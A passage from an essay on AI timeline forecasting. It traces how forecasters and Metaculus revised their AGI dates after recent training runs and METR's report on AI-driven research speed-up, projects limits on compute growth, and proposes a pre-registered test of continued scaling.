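| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; previously even odds before 2029 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic | No |

Training runs explain little of this. Of the forecasters in the table, only Kokotajlo, when he changed his forecast in February 2025, named the pretraining slowdown as an influence on when AGI would arrive, and he called the benchmark argument the main reason. GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February, so he may have been reacting to the earlier reports about Orion. Two months later, Lifland moved his forecast a year in the other direction.

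GPT-5's release prompted Greenblatt to write *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), but he later told a reader that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". He explains that he had thought much larger-scale RL and successful large runs might let models do eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Progress on METR's measure was about 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, but there was no such jump. He also thought that pretraining was giving weaker returns than before, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't based on a substantially better base model.

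Greenblatt reduced his chance of full automation by the start of 2033 much less, from 50 to 45 per cent. This is reasonable, because the absence of a sudden jump is evidence mainly against the earliest dates. At the time, he expected task lengths to double about every 170 days for two years. By mid-2026, METR's trend showed them doubling about every four months since 2024, so the growth he expected was somewhat too slow.

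Metaculus moved in the same direction as these forecasters during 2025. Its date for AGI went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 about a year later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The article attributes the change in mood mostly to the limits of reasoning models, whose skill in maths and code had not carried over to tasks such as booking a flight. Much of their improvement also seemed to come from expensive extra thinking time. Wiblin, who wrote the article, partly withdrew the point about thinking time six months later, after Redwood Research found that the cost of running models had kept pace with the value of the tasks. Metaculus combines individual forecasts without combining the reasons for them, so nobody can say what share of the 28-month shift came from GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

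Forecasts also need to answer the same question to be comparable. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question with easier criteria, had an estimate of October 2027 in late October 2025. Comparing that estimate with the date for AGI could suggest a six-year delay that never occurred. The AI Futures Project complained that the press had made a similar error by comparing the most likely year in its old forecast with the median of its new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) did put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model, but largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point, and no training run contributed to the change.

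The Forecasting Research Institute's panels can't show the effect of a particular run either. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070. In spring 2026, superforecasters' answers implied roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2047. The people and the definitions differed, but the change is large. GPT-4 and every large run since came between the two surveys, so the change can't be traced to any one of them.

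The forecasts of the institute's panel can be used to check the pessimism that followed GPT-5. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected models to handle three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April.

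Todd says he erred because in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. Averaging the two was sensible, but he should have expected to be wrong in one direction or the other. A year earlier the errors had gone the other way. Epoch AI found that forecasters had overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025, and its reviewer did not think the forecasters should change their views much as a group.

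During 2026 the reasons for changing forecasts shifted further from training runs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were a faster trend in task length and the performance of new coding agents. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly, using revenue and the speed-up that programmers reported. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, noted that progress in 2026 might be faster than the model's inputs reflected because of a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning gains from pretraining that companies could have had earlier but had not yet taken. OpenAI's falling loss suggests he was right to worry about this.

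The largest revision came in November. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by then. When they treated that speed-up as known in the model, they got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September.

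A result this unexpected should also raise doubts about the measurement. Suppose, again for illustration, that METR would report such a speed-up 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4 per cent estimate would then think the speed-up had only a 25 per cent chance of being real. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model had been wrong, which is defensible given how well METR's figure fits Anthropic's own reports. But their new forecast depends heavily on one partly redacted report.

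### Why growth in compute sets a date

The argument about returns can't stay open forever, because companies can't keep increasing compute at the recent pace. The LessWrong reply about scale gives a projection for the largest training systems. Assuming that a run uses a whole system for 95 days at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the figures become multiples of GPT-4's training compute:

| Year | Maximum speed of the system (FLOP a second) | Possible run, as a multiple of GPT-4's compute |
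|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 10²⁰ | 16 |
| 2026 | 10²¹ | 160 |
| 2028, at the recent pace | 1.2 × 10²² | 1,900 |
| 2030, if growth is slower | 2.5 × 10²² | 3,900 |

The figure for 2022 is close to GPT-4's actual compute, which is a partial check on the method. Lee's projection for Microsoft's Wisconsin site at the end of 2027 also fits, at about 700 times GPT-4's compute over 95 days. These figures are upper limits, because companies also need chips for experiments and customers. The 2026 system is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which could in principle support a far larger run than any known so far.

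Chips are the most obvious limit. Wiblin estimated in July 2026 that the world's AI compute was tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only 20 per cent a year. Part of the difference comes from better chips, and part from factories switching from phones, games and ordinary computers to AI. On current trends, AI would use such a large share of chips and memory by 2030 that little other production would remain to switch.

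Money could run short around the same time. 80,000 Hours suggests that by 2032 the next step up might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, which investors would be unlikely to fund unless AI was already replacing human labour on a large scale. Electricity and technical staff could also become scarce. The article describes 2028 to 2032 as a potentially make-or-break period for AGI.

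By a rough calculation, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year once AI can no longer take chips from other uses, compared with about 3.5-fold a year in the projection to 2028. This assumes that chip factories grow by 20 per cent a year and that a dollar buys about 40 per cent more compute each year, as it did over the past decade. A tenfold increase in compute would then take more than four years instead of less than two.

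The effect on a forecast depends on how much more compute the forecaster thinks AGI needs. The table shows the wait after a 2028 system at 1,900 times GPT-4's compute, if methods stay the same:

| Compute needed for AGI, as a multiple of GPT-4's | Wait at 3.5-fold growth a year | Wait at 1.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 100,000 | 3.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 years | 11.8 years |

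Someone who expects AGI from systems that companies will have by 2028 would not need to change their forecast. Someone who thinks AGI needs a million times GPT-4's compute would have to add almost seven years. A forecaster who thinks the main obstacles are law, robotics or some missing idea would have less reason to change their forecast, because it never depended much on compute.

Better methods could make up for slower growth in compute, but Davidson notes that progress on methods that depend on scale might slow too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and human research staff to push those dates back, before any speed-up from AI research assistants.

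A forecaster can therefore expect both a slowdown and AGI soon. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, predicts that growth in task length will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounts for a large share of compute spending, but still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI.

If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, forecasters who relied on scaling should lower the chance they give to each following year, and their forecasts should spread out. The AI Futures Project made the same point when a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty. It said that more data usually should, but that if timelines seem to be getting longer, the remaining probability spreads over many later years in which compute and research staff grow more slowly.

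### A test fixed in advance

A company could design its next large training run as a proper test of continued scaling, although it is too late to add better controls to the runs made since GPT-4. The company would have to settle five things with an outside evaluator before training began.

1. **Compute.** The company publishes the planned training compute, with separate figures for pretraining, post-training and the generation of training text by other models.
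2. **Smaller versions.** It also trains models with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute, using the same methods and kinds of data. Together they add 11 per cent to the cost of pretraining.
3. **Fresh text.** The evaluator measures each base model's loss on text written after the training data ends, from several domains such as code, news, science and fiction. It reports loss per byte, so a change of tokeniser can't affect the result.
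4. **Identical post-training.** All three base models get the same post-training, with several different amounts of reasoning RL, and equal compute for answering test questions.
5. **A stated prediction.** The company gives a range for the final loss and for scores after post-training, says which results would count as a failure, and agrees to publish whatever happens.

The smaller versions make it possible to test the full run without knowing the floor in the scaling law, which is uncertain. With the published Chinchilla constants, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 70 per cent as much as the one before. If loss falls by 0.050 between the two smaller models, it should fall by another 0.035 in the full run, or 0.033 with the corrected constants. A fall of only 0.010 would be a clear failure. In practice, a company would use an exponent fitted to its own small runs.

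Disappointing scores after post-training should move a timeline forecast more than a loss slightly worse than predicted, since transformative AI depends on what models can do.

A failure in this test might be 90 per cent likely if scaling has stalled and 10 per cent likely if it hasn't. After a failure, a forecaster who started at even odds would put the chance of a stall at 90 per cent, compared with 58 per cent after GPT-4.5 in the earlier example. Yet the forecaster who began with a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 would lower it only to 22 per cent. The drop is small because the forecast depends only partly on scaling, and a better test doesn't change that.

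A company may not want to share its results because they would help competitors and might embarrass it in front of investors. It could limit the help to competitors by letting the evaluator see everything but publish only ratios, such as how much more compute the full run used and how far its loss fell compared with the previous step. Those ratios would be enough to judge the returns.

### Unreleased models and delayed runs

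Without such an agreement, outsiders see only the models that companies choose to show them, which can bias the evidence either way. Meta shelved Behemoth when it compared poorly with other models, so weak results may be more common among large runs than among released models. A company may also hold back its strongest model because it considers the model dangerous. Anthropic chose to publish a score showing that in November 2026 its best internal model was about 7 points ahead of its best public one on the company's index. That gap equals three or four months of progress at the pace of its releases since June.

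A missing release is therefore ambiguous. The model may have failed, it may be too expensive to serve, or it may work so well that the company is using it only for its own research. A delayed training run is just as hard to interpret. It is evidence of weak returns if the company learned from smaller experiments that the run wouldn't be worthwhile, but not if the company is improving its security or waiting for chips.

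The effect of a deliberate delay on a forecast should also depend on what is being forecast. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a pause for safety shouldn't change them. Metaculus forecasts when AGI will actually arrive, so the same pause should move its date later, even if every large run so far has performed as predicted.

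A company's public statements can leave out what a forecaster most needs. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting that threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI research rather than extra compute as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders have to decide how much to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence that Anthropic removed.
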